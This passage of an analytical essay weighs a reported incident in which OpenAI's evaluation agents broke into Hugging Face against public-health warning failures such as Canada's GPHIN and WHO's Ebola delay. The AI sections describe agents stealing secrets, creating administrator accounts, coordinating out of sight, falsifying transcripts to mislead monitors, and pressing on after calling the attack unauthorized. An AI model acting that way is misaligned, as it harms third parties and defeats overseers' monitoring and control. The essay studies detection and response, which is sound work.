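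Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. According to the technical report, this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials because an intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that the intruder was its own agents. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

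| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access, 26 May, 18:24 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 53.7 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | First Hugging Face secrets exposed, 11 July, 04:38 | 3.2 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| First Hugging Face secrets exposed, 11 July, 04:38 | Last recorded action there, 13 July, 14:14 | 2.4 days |
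| Last recorded action there, 13 July, 14:14 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 5.9 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation, 17:37 | 5.6 hours |

The agents extended their access in the roughly five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped runs. By 14:43 they had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, which might help an intruder interfere with the monitoring. By 15:59 they controlled the machine underneath the package server, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved the task OpenAI had actually set it.

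Agents in a separate run that day found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen on 13 July and left where others could read it. They used it to make themselves administrators. In the six days since the theft, nobody at OpenAI had noticed it or replaced the key.

Containment continued after the runs were stopped. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they began to stop the evaluation. In the first hours of that day, they removed a total of 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

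OpenAI's published timeline does not show how much of the five and a half hours went to recognising the problem, deciding what to do and acting. The alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based, so staff may have been slow to see it. If so, better paging would help. They may also have seen it at once and spent the time working out what it meant, in which case clearer authority to stop an evaluation would help.

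### How Hugging Face found the intruder

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate important security signals from daily noise. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that this system linked several signals and flagged the break-in "earlier this week". That probably means Monday 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut the agents' network access. If so, Hugging Face detected the intrusion within 2.4 days of the first exposed secret.

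Detection could have been faster. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the company's later, more detailed account. Several layers of security produced signals during the attack, according to that account, but nobody connected them in time or raised their severity. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, adds that each of the first probes was too weak on its own to meet the threshold for escalation. By Monday the agents had probably had administrator access for more than a day.

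Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Agents work at the same pace all week, so a company that responds more slowly on weekends gives them more time to act.

After the intrusion, investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to explain. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company reports that this took hours instead of the usual days, although it did not have people do the same work for comparison. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the attacking agents had disguised the data they sent out.

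The investigators were also lucky with the evidence. The agents had run much of the attack from a machine belonging to a customer of another cloud company. In an extract published in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face explains that it recovered some of the agents' own logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion. A victim that simply disconnected its servers would have had less evidence.

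Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work. The analysis involved submitting real attack commands, and the safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face has not said how long the refusals delayed the analysis, but it advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

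A safeguard meant to prevent misuse hindered the response, so the defenders used GLM-5.2, a model that no developer could restrict. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that defenders need broad access to capable AI, though attackers can download GLM-5.2 just as easily. Providers can reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the incident.

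Recovery took a lot of work even with a good reconstruction of what had happened. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because code from the test was scattered across its systems and looked just like software that hides an intruder. The damage to customers was small. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data.

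### Scoring the case against 7-1-7

Whether OpenAI met the 7-1-7 target's 7-day limit for detection depends on which event counts as the start and which signal counts as detection.

| Event counted as onset | Signal counted as detection | Delay | Within 7 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet, 26 May | An internal team notices, late May | Probably a few days at most | Probably |
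| Agents first reach the internet, 26 May | Alert of 19 July | 53.7 days | No |
| Agents gain control of the package server, 26 June | Alert of 27 June | About a day | Yes |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Alert of 19 July | 11.5 days | No |
| Agents obtain Hugging Face's secrets, 11 July | Alert of 19 July | 8.3 days | No |
| Agents retake the package server, 13 July | Alert of 19 July | 6.1 days | Yes |

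The target counts the first record of a problem as detection, even if nobody recognises the problem, so OpenAI probably met the detection requirement in May. It then badly missed the notification requirement, because the responsible leaders still did not know about the problem on 5 July. Measured from 26 June instead, OpenAI detected the problem in time but acted a day or two too late, after the server had crashed.

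The period that mattered most to Hugging Face began on 8 July. Measured from that date, OpenAI missed the detection target by four and a half days but met the other two targets. People with the power to stop the evaluation knew within hours of the alert, Hugging Face heard the next day, and the main emergency measures were in place within the week. However, on 29 July OpenAI found one more copy from the same model family still running.

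Whichever of these dates is used, Hugging Face detected the intrusion in time, and it closed the holes quickly. Its notification is harder to judge. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. Without knowing that, it could not alert the one company able to switch them off.

A perfect score would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the seven days from 8 July ended on 15 July, two days after the intrusion was over. To protect Hugging Face, OpenAI had to detect the agents, decide what to do and act within the 3.2 days before the agents obtained the first secrets. When the agents found the 14 credentials on 10 July, about 19 hours of that time remained. A target for incidents like this one would have to be set in hours.

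### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

Before the incident, OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes down, on much of its training and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations involved in the incident. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during evaluation or trial-and-error training. For its stronger Astra-class models, it requires monitoring whenever they have access to tools.

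The company also set a 30-minute limit for the system to notify security and research staff after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. When it published the rules in August, OpenAI was still building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

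Together the limits allow an hour from the monitor's signal to a pause. On 19 July, that hour would have ended at 13:03, 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents had read the 956 secrets.

The second rule matters more than the first, because on 27 June staff had the information within a day and still let the evaluation continue. Faster notification would not have changed their advice. The second rule requires a pause when there is uncertainty, so anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alert is false. This could still fail, because staff on 27 June had traced the scan to a hacking test, and a tired responder could accept that explanation again and call the alert false. OpenAI is therefore drawing up a list of behaviour that requires escalation whatever the purpose of the test, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

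Pausing by default is practical only if severe alerts are rarely wrong. METR's investigators report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 30,000 and the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert on 0.1% of them, staff would get 30 false alerts within a few days. Each would take up to half an hour to resolve or end in a pause. A security team could handle that many, but at a 1% rate it would get 300 and would soon be under pressure to quickly dismiss alerts as false.

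### Would the new monitoring have caught it in time?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day would have been enough time to prevent the breach, even if the response had been no faster than it was on 19 July.

Part of the claim is easy to believe, because the agents were not subtle. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went on considering it. There were also many agents to catch. METR found that more than 50 had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on the evening of 8 July, about two days before the breach. Suppose a poor monitor recognises only 10% of the agents taking part, and its misses are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of the first 50 is

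1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

The same monitor would have only a 10% chance of catching an agent that worked alone.

The evidence for the claim is weaker than it sounds, however, because OpenAI used the incident to make its monitor more sensitive to the behaviour involved, then tested the monitoring on the same incident. Google's revised flu model had the same advantage when it matched the 2009 outbreak, which its engineers had used to build it. OpenAI has not published how the monitor it had in early July would have performed on these transcripts, or how many harmless runs the improved one flags. METR's investigators did not check the claim, which was outside their agreed scope.

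An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The claim assumes that staff who received one on 9 or 10 July would have stopped the evaluation, although their colleagues had advised against doing so two weeks earlier. The new pause rule makes that assumption reasonable, but stopping the evaluation would then depend as much on the rule as on the monitor.

The monitor also depends on agents leaving its records intact. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making one command look like another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read, though the two findings may concern different records. The agents revealed the falsification by discussing it openly in their reasoning, so a monitor would have less evidence if a model reasoned silently.

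So the claim is credible for a repeat of this incident, but we can infer little from it about a different one. OpenAI could test the claim better by running the early-July monitor, unchanged, on the July transcripts. It could also run the current monitor on cases that weren't used to tune it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing. Transcripts of those episodes, mixed with thousands of ordinary runs, would let outsiders count both misses and false alarms.

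According to a *New York Times* report reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, two employees had told executives months before the incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models during tests.

### Did detection work, or did the victim catch what the developer missed?

In its first statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the agents on its own systems before the two companies spoke. On this reading, detection worked at both companies, Hugging Face contained an unprecedented attack within days, and customers lost very little.

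By contrast, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know until a week later that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

The August report supports Forlini's account of OpenAI's role. The activity OpenAI's team discovered on 19 July was a later attack on OpenAI's own network. None of OpenAI's own alerts led it to stop the agents while they were inside Hugging Face, and it connected the two intrusions only by comparing information with Hugging Face.

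Hugging Face did detect and contain the intrusion, but the loss was small partly because of luck. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. The number of actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on 13 July, so the attack was already shrinking when the company cut the agents off. The agents were still doing harm, however, and downloaded the company's source code in the first hour of 13 July. It was also lucky that they were only looking for a way to pass a test, because an intruder that wanted to destroy data would have had administrator access for long enough to do it.

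The incident can be used to support each of the three positions. Hugging Face's defences worked at the point of attack, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor want them. Supporters of prevention can reply that stricter isolation at OpenAI would have spared Hugging Face the attack, and that a worse intruder would have done disastrous damage with more than two days of access. The case perhaps fits the layered view best, because the layer that worked belonged to a different company, with different tools and managers. OpenAI cannot take credit for that layer, though, because it had not arranged for it. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, similarly objects to describing the agents as having "gone rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the company that created the conditions for the breach.

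People or tools at OpenAI noticed something wrong in May, in June and on 5 July, so detection was not the company's main problem before the break-in. Each time, the people who saw part of the problem either didn't know the rest or chose to let the work continue. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and OpenAI's own monitoring then raised no alert for 11 days. The alert came only because the agents had attacked OpenAI itself. Otherwise, the company would have depended on Hugging Face to trace the break-in back to it. If the victim had been a hospital with no AI triage and no model of its own to read the logs, tracing it might have taken far longer.

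## Whether institutions act on a warning

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated a correct alarm within a day and advised letting the evaluation continue. Health agencies have also failed to act on correct warnings, with far worse results. Official reviewers have searched the agencies' emails, minutes and approval rules to find out why.

### Canada's early-warning network stopped sending alerts

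Canada set up the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) in 1997 to scan the world's news for outbreaks. Software collects about 7,000 articles a day and discards half, and analysts read the rest. If an analyst finds something serious, the network can email subscribers an alert with the article and a note on how reliable its source is. In 2020 about 970 people subscribed to these alerts, more than half of them outside Canada.

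The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021) found that the network sent between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018. In 2018 its parent body, the Public Health Agency of Canada, began requiring senior management to approve alerts. The network then sent one alert in 2019 and one in 2020, and neither concerned COVID-19.

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) detected the COVID-19 outbreak on 30 December 2019, the same day as other systems. At 10:30 pm, the analyst on duty found an article about unexplained pneumonia in China and put it in the next morning's daily report, which goes only to Canadian officials. By the morning of 1 January, the president of the Public Health Agency of Canada and the chief public health officer were passing the news to other parts of the government. The agency's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review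 Panel Final Report* (2021), by three outside reviewers, found no evidence that the network could have spotted the outbreak earlier.

The missing alert therefore did little to delay Canada's own leaders. It may have delayed foreign subscribers more, although agency officials told the auditors that other international sources had already spread the news. In testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, Auditor General Karen Hogan said it was speculative whether an alert would have changed the course of the virus, but she thought the agency had not used the network as intended.

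The analysts never proposed an alert about COVID-19, so no manager blocked one. An approval step can suppress warnings this way if people stop proposing alerts they expect managers to refuse. The Public Health Agency of Canada's independent review found no written instructions for the new approval procedure. Some senior managers could not say what the alerts were for or who received them, and some feared that readers would mistake an alert for the Canadian government's official position. Nobody told subscribers about the change, so they could have taken the lack of alerts as good news.

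A longer delay followed inside the agency. Its emergency plan called for an assessment of whether the new disease could become a pandemic and how that would affect Canada. Instead, staff wrote five rapid assessments between January and mid-March 2020, using a trial method that considered only the risk at that moment. The first four rated the risk as low. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found little discussion of that rating in the minutes of the two main response committees.

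On 12 March, when Canada had 138 confirmed cases, provincial and territorial health officials called for aggressive measures. The agency raised the rating to high on 16 March, when there were 401 cases. Confirmed cases were doubling about every 2.6 days, partly because of wider testing. An agency that measures only today's risk will rate a fast-growing outbreak as low until it is already large.

### WHO took 138 days to declare an Ebola emergency

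On 23 March 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced an outbreak of Ebola in Guinea. Its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. Margaret Chan, then director-general, did so on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died.

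WHO's headquarters had received strong warnings months earlier. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* carries an Associated Press investigation based on internal documents. In mid-April, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office wrote to Geneva that the known cases were "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for experienced responders. By 4 June, senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Sylvie Briand, head of the epidemic diseases department, replied that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the affected countries. According to a memo to Chan on 10 June, even calling a committee to discuss the question "could be seen as a hostile act".

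The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which reviewed the response at the request of WHO's executive board, judged the delay unjustifiable. It found that some national authorities had at first denied the extent of the outbreak, and that WHO was reluctant to challenge governments or damage their economies. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had stayed small, which made this one look less dangerous. Many people had also criticized WHO's 2009 emergency declaration over H1N1 flu as excessive, which made it harder for WHO to declare another.

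The economic worry was realistic. More than 40 countries imposed restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice and significantly interfered with international traffic. The restrictions hurt the affected countries and made it harder for health workers and supplies to reach them. Bruce Aylward, WHO's top Ebola official, told the Associated Press that the declaration had led people to restrict travel when it should have led them to send help. But help also followed the declaration, with the United States ordering up to 3,000 troops to West Africa and Cuba sending more than 400 health workers.

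WHO denied that politics had influenced the timing of its Ebola emergency declaration, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. Honigsbaum (2017) explains the timing differently in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, using internal documents and interviews. He argues that by 2014 health officials had come to see Ebola mainly as a neglected tropical disease, so their system for ranking threats gave it low priority.

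Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. A braver director-general might have overcome the fear of offending governments, but courage would not help if a ranking system kept the warning low on the list. OpenAI's staff may have misclassified the 27 June alarm in a similar way.

### Most countries waited through February 2020

WHO moved faster over COVID-19. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided over whether to declare an emergency, but the director-general declared one on 30 January, when there were only 98 known infections outside China. The committee said countries could still interrupt the spread if they quickly found and isolated cases, traced contacts and promoted social distancing.

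Most countries did not take forceful action against COVID-19 until March 2020. *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, calls February 2020 "a lost month". Many governments acted only after 11 March, when WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic. By then, 114 countries had reported a total of 118,000 cases.

Calling the outbreak a pandemic had no legal effect, because the regulations did not mention pandemics. The January declaration was already the strongest alarm WHO could raise, but many governments did not understand this. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response also found that governments thought it would be cheaper to "wait and see" while they were uncertain how serious the virus was.

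The panel reviewed 28 countries and found that the ones that recognised the threat early and acted before they were certain did much better. Several of these had suffered badly from SARS in 2003, and had then set up central health agencies and clear chains of command. National responses worked best where everyone knew who had the authority to decide.

This supports preparing authority in advance, but it doesn't prove that a chain of command alone saves lives. People who remember an epidemic may also follow health advice more readily. The panel chose countries partly by their death rates, so it knew how each had fared when it judged their decisions.

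Governments that decided to act also needed equipment. In early February, WHO warned of four- to six-month delays for masks and protective suits. Countries had built stockpiles after the 2009 flu pandemic but had let them run down.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response suggests assuming that a new respiratory disease spreads between people unless specific evidence shows that it doesn't. This rule would lead to some unnecessary precautions, but officials could act before they had proof of danger. Similarly, OpenAI's rule is to pause an activity after a severe alert unless staff can show that the alert is false.

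### The US centre that could not get the data

In 2007, the US Congress created the National Biosurveillance Integration Center to combine federal information on the health of people, animals and plants with data on food and the environment. The centre was supposed to find patterns that no single agency could see. GAO's *Challenges and Options for the National Biosurveillance Integration Center* (2015) found that, of 19 federal partners surveyed, only five shared raw data with the centre and only three provided a dedicated member of staff. A 2009 GAO audit had found that only two of 11 partner agencies had assigned anyone to it.

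Some agencies had legal reasons for refusing to share data. The Food and Drug Administration could not release companies' confidential information, and agreements with state and local governments limited what the CDC could pass on. Other agencies worried that a leak might harm agricultural trade, or that the Department of Homeland Security, which ran the centre, would share data outside the health field. The law called for agencies to use their "best efforts", which left them free to refuse.

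Without the data, the centre relied heavily on news and other agencies' existing reports. Eight of the 11 agencies with major roles in biosurveillance told GAO that the centre's products helped them identify outbreaks little or not at all. They usually got the same information sooner from one another. They therefore had little reason to give the centre more data, which it needed to improve its products.

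The centre later became more useful. GAO's *National Biosurveillance Integration Center Has Taken Steps to Address Challenges* (2023) reports that 11 of 12 agencies used its products to follow global outbreaks, and that several had found them particularly helpful early in the COVID-19 pandemic. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2015, because GAO chose agencies that already knew the products or worked with the centre. The centre still lacked clear measures of its performance.

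### Why a correct warning stalls

An official deciding whether to raise an alarm rarely faces the same balance of risks as the public. The official will be blamed for closed borders and lost trade if the alarm is false, but will share the blame with many other people and decisions if they wait and an epidemic grows.

Suppose a false alarm would cost $1 billion and a timely true alarm would prevent $9 billion of harm. By the rule for costly responses, C / (C + H), raising the alarm is worthwhile once the danger is more than 10% likely. Now suppose the official feels the full cost of a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from waiting. Their threshold is

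1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

These invented numbers illustrate how a sensible official can read the evidence correctly and still wait too long. The harm may double several times before the evidence is strong enough to raise the probability from 10% to 53%. A better detector can shorten the wait by providing stronger evidence, but it does not change the official's incentives.

Each additional approver can raise the threshold for sending an alert. An analyst may think a 10% chance is worth reporting, but a manager who fears a diplomatic complaint may require 50%. The alert then won't go out until the estimated chance reaches 50%, however good the analyst is.

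Unclear authority also causes delay, because each person may assume that a warning is someone else's responsibility. Canada's health agency had 82 separate surveillance systems. The post of chief health surveillance officer, whose role was to oversee such work, had been empty since 2017, and the agency had not reassigned the post's main leadership duties.

Institutions can also fail to act on a warning when they have clear authority to do so. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) points out that WHO failed to use powers it already had during the Ebola outbreak. Joanne Liu, the president of Doctors Without Borders, reportedly told WHO Director-General Margaret Chan in July 2014 that she had the authority to declare an emergency and needed to use it.

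Funding for preparedness also tends to fall between crises. Canada's network had the equivalent of 16.4 full-time staff in 2010–11 and 10.9 in 2019–20. WHO's outbreak department shrank by about a fifth in 2013, and a scientist there warned in June 2014 that the agency was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". A review after the 2009 flu pandemic proposed a $100 million crisis fund, but no one created it. In 2015 the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel called for a fund of the same size.

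In 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations to add a "pandemic emergency", and the amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. The new alarm deals with the confusion of February 2020, when governments were waiting for WHO to declare a "pandemic", a word that had no legal meaning. But it ranks above the existing emergency alarm. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel had wanted an intermediate alarm below that one, so that WHO could call for help earlier without declaring a full emergency.

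The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. Losing one of its largest funders makes it harder for WHO to keep emergency staff between crises.

### Warnings about AI also arrive late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

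A delay of about three months could have several causes. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, it needed better monitoring. If staff knew in June but did not recognise that the portal belonged to a government, they needed a better way to identify victims. If managers knew and chose to wait, the company needed a firm deadline for telling victims. To find the right remedy, an investigation would have to establish when OpenAI discovered the breach, when it identified the victim and when it decided to notify the government.

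Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. These disclosures help other companies look for the same faults. But a company can publish only the cases it has noticed, and when disclosure is voluntary, it chooses which of those to reveal. Johnson reports that many researchers suspect there were hundreds or thousands of escapes over the summer, so the published cases could be a small share of the total.

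Employees are another source of warnings if they feel free to give them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

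The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are not enough to establish who is right. A company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, but an outside evaluator cannot do its work if staff are afraid to talk to it. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who are unsure which conversations are allowed may say less. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that WHO lacked a culture of open and critical discussion between senior leaders and staff, and that warnings either failed to reach the leaders or did not register with them.

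Clear written rules would reduce this risk. A company could publish a list of the facts that any researcher may give an approved evaluator without asking a manager, and of the material that needs permission. Researchers would then know what they may share, and outsiders could judge a later dispute against the rules.

### What the reporting laws require

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The EU and California deadlines in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues, and the New York rules come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

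| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | New York State | National market surveillance authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
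| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None listed | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death |
| Main power behind the law | Fines | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation | Orders to withdraw or recall a system, and fines |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2026 in the Act as adopted |

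In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Separate rules in the Act require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission can also ask these developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine them if they refuse.

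The two state laws rely mainly on fines. A California official who received a report that an agent was out of control could warn other agencies and possible victims, but would have no power under SB 53 to order the developer to switch it off.

None of these laws would clearly have brought the Medicare breach to the Australian government's attention. Sidhu and colleagues show that California's definition, which New York has adopted, mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. An intrusion with minor effects would count only under the clause on models that deceive their developer. The European definition covers violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, which might include unlawful access to health data. But a report under any of these laws would have gone to California, New York or Europe, because none of the laws requires a developer to notify a foreign victim.

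The deadlines also start only when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can meet every deadline because it seldom discovers anything to report. OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack two days after the alert that exposed it, faster than any of the usual deadlines in the table, but the attack was already over.

Incident reports can still protect the next victim. If one developer reports that agents are escaping through a package server, others can close the same route. But if developers have 15 days to report, agents at other companies may find the route before the report arrives.

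### Whether reporting duties and rehearsals would fix this

Supporters of layered protection can reply that these failures have known causes, and that laws and practice can fix them. There is some evidence for this. Health workers in Thailand nearly always met a rule requiring them to report the most dangerous diseases within three hours, and officials in countries that had experienced SARS knew who was in charge when COVID-19 arrived.

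Other evidence suggests that a written duty achieves little by itself. The International Health Regulations require countries to assess urgent events within 48 hours, to report possible international emergencies within the next 24, and to build the capacity to do both. By November 2014, seven years after the regulations took effect, only 64 countries had told WHO that they had the required capacity. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported their status.

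People also miss deadlines when they lack the means to meet them. Canada's provinces and territories agreed to send details of each COVID-19 case to the national health agency within 24 hours. From February to June 2020, they did so for 4% of cases. The agency blamed data that was not yet available and problems with managing information.

Inspections can miss the weakness too. In 2018, Canada received the highest possible score for disease surveillance in an international evaluation, and the evaluators praised the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) as the foundation of its early-warning system. The Public Health Agency of Canada began to restrict alerts that same year, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada. Confirming that a country has analysts, software and a list of subscribers doesn't show whether anyone will send a warning.

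Rehearsals test behaviour more directly. Canada had not completed a national pandemic exercise before COVID-19 arrived, and the auditors thought one could have clarified each government's role and exposed obstacles. But most exercises leave out the pressure that delayed the Ebola declaration. In an exercise, officials can close a border without harming trade, and engineers can stop a training run without angering an executive.

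The unannounced staged incidents that test an AI company's monitors could also test its decisions if they happen during real work. The engineer on duty would have to decide whether to pause an actual evaluation and lose computing time. Managers could then record how long the engineer took and whether anyone tried to overrule the pause. They should treat a reasonable pause as a success even though the danger was staged, because otherwise staff will learn to wait.

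A company runs so many agents that it can repeat such tests every month, whereas a health minister may face one pandemic in a career. The company should therefore find it fairly easy to rehearse using its authority to stop a single evaluation. Shutting down a data centre or warning the world about a widely used model is more like declaring an international emergency, because it is rare, expensive and politically difficult.

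For decisions like these, changing incentives may help more than running another drill. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel suggested insurance that would compensate countries for economic damage after they report an outbreak. A law on AI incidents could reduce penalties for a developer that promptly reports its own agent's escape and increase them for one that hides it. The reduction would have to be limited, or companies might treat a quick report as a substitute for preventing escapes.

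An intermediate alarm would also help. Suppose the official in the earlier example could issue a provisional notice that would cost $50 million if it proved false and would prevent $3 billion of harm if the danger were real. If the official still felt only a tenth of the harm from waiting, they would act at a probability of

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.3) ≈ 14%

That is well below the 53% needed for the full alarm. In an AI incident, whoever issues such a notice might ask other companies to search their logs and change exposed passwords without yet naming a culprit.

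The health record supports preparing detection as one safeguard among several more than it supports relying on it. Reporting laws and rehearsals can speed up routine decisions, and companies have enough small incidents to practise on. The delays were worst where a warning was unfamiliar and acting on it was expensive, which is also where a detection-first strategy has the least room for delay. An AI incident office would need the power to obtain logs, which the US biosurveillance centre lacked and which legislators can grant. It would also need to be willing to use its powers, as WHO was not in 2014, and legislators can't guarantee that.

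## What responders can stop, recall or repair

An official who is willing to act on a warning still needs a response that works. Some outbreaks already had one when the warning came, but for others scientists had to develop it while people were dying.

### Why isolation stopped SARS but not COVID-19

Health authorities ended the SARS epidemic of 2003 even though they started late. According to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*, China took no state-level measures until February 2003, about three months after the outbreak began, and a nationwide response started only after a second outbreak in Beijing that April. China imposed large-scale measures against COVID-19 within two months, but the virus still spread around the world.

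People with SARS were most infectious 7 to 10 days after their symptoms began, as *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2* explains, so hospitals could isolate patients before they infected many others. But for COVID-19, *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate that a third to a half of transmission happened before symptoms began. That estimate comes from only 40 pairs of people in which one had infected the other.

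Suppose each patient infects *R* others if nobody intervenes, and a share *s* of those infections happens before symptoms. If doctors isolate a share *e* of patients as soon as they fall ill, each patient infects an average of

*R* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*)]

The epidemic shrinks if the result is below one. With *R* = 3 and invented values for *s*, the results are:

| Infections before symptoms | Doctors isolate 75% of patients | Doctors isolate every patient |
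|---|---|---|
| 5%, as with a virus like SARS | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 40%, as with a virus like COVID-19 | 1.65 | 1.2 |

Doctors can miss a quarter of patients with the first virus and still end the epidemic. With the second, even perfect isolation fails.

Authorities then have to find infected people who feel well. In the model in *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*, this is difficult because many tests go to uninfected people, which delays results for the infected. Authorities can also restrict everyone's movements, but this is costly and does not stop all transmission. In records of 1,178 infected people in Hunan, China, *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2* found that the risk of transmission within households rose under strict distancing.

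Shutting down every AI agent that a monitor flags is like isolating patients with symptoms. It works if agents do something the monitor can recognise before they do much damage. Otherwise the company has to restrict agents that look harmless, which will noticeably disrupt service for its customers.

### What a vaccine in 100 days would leave uncovered

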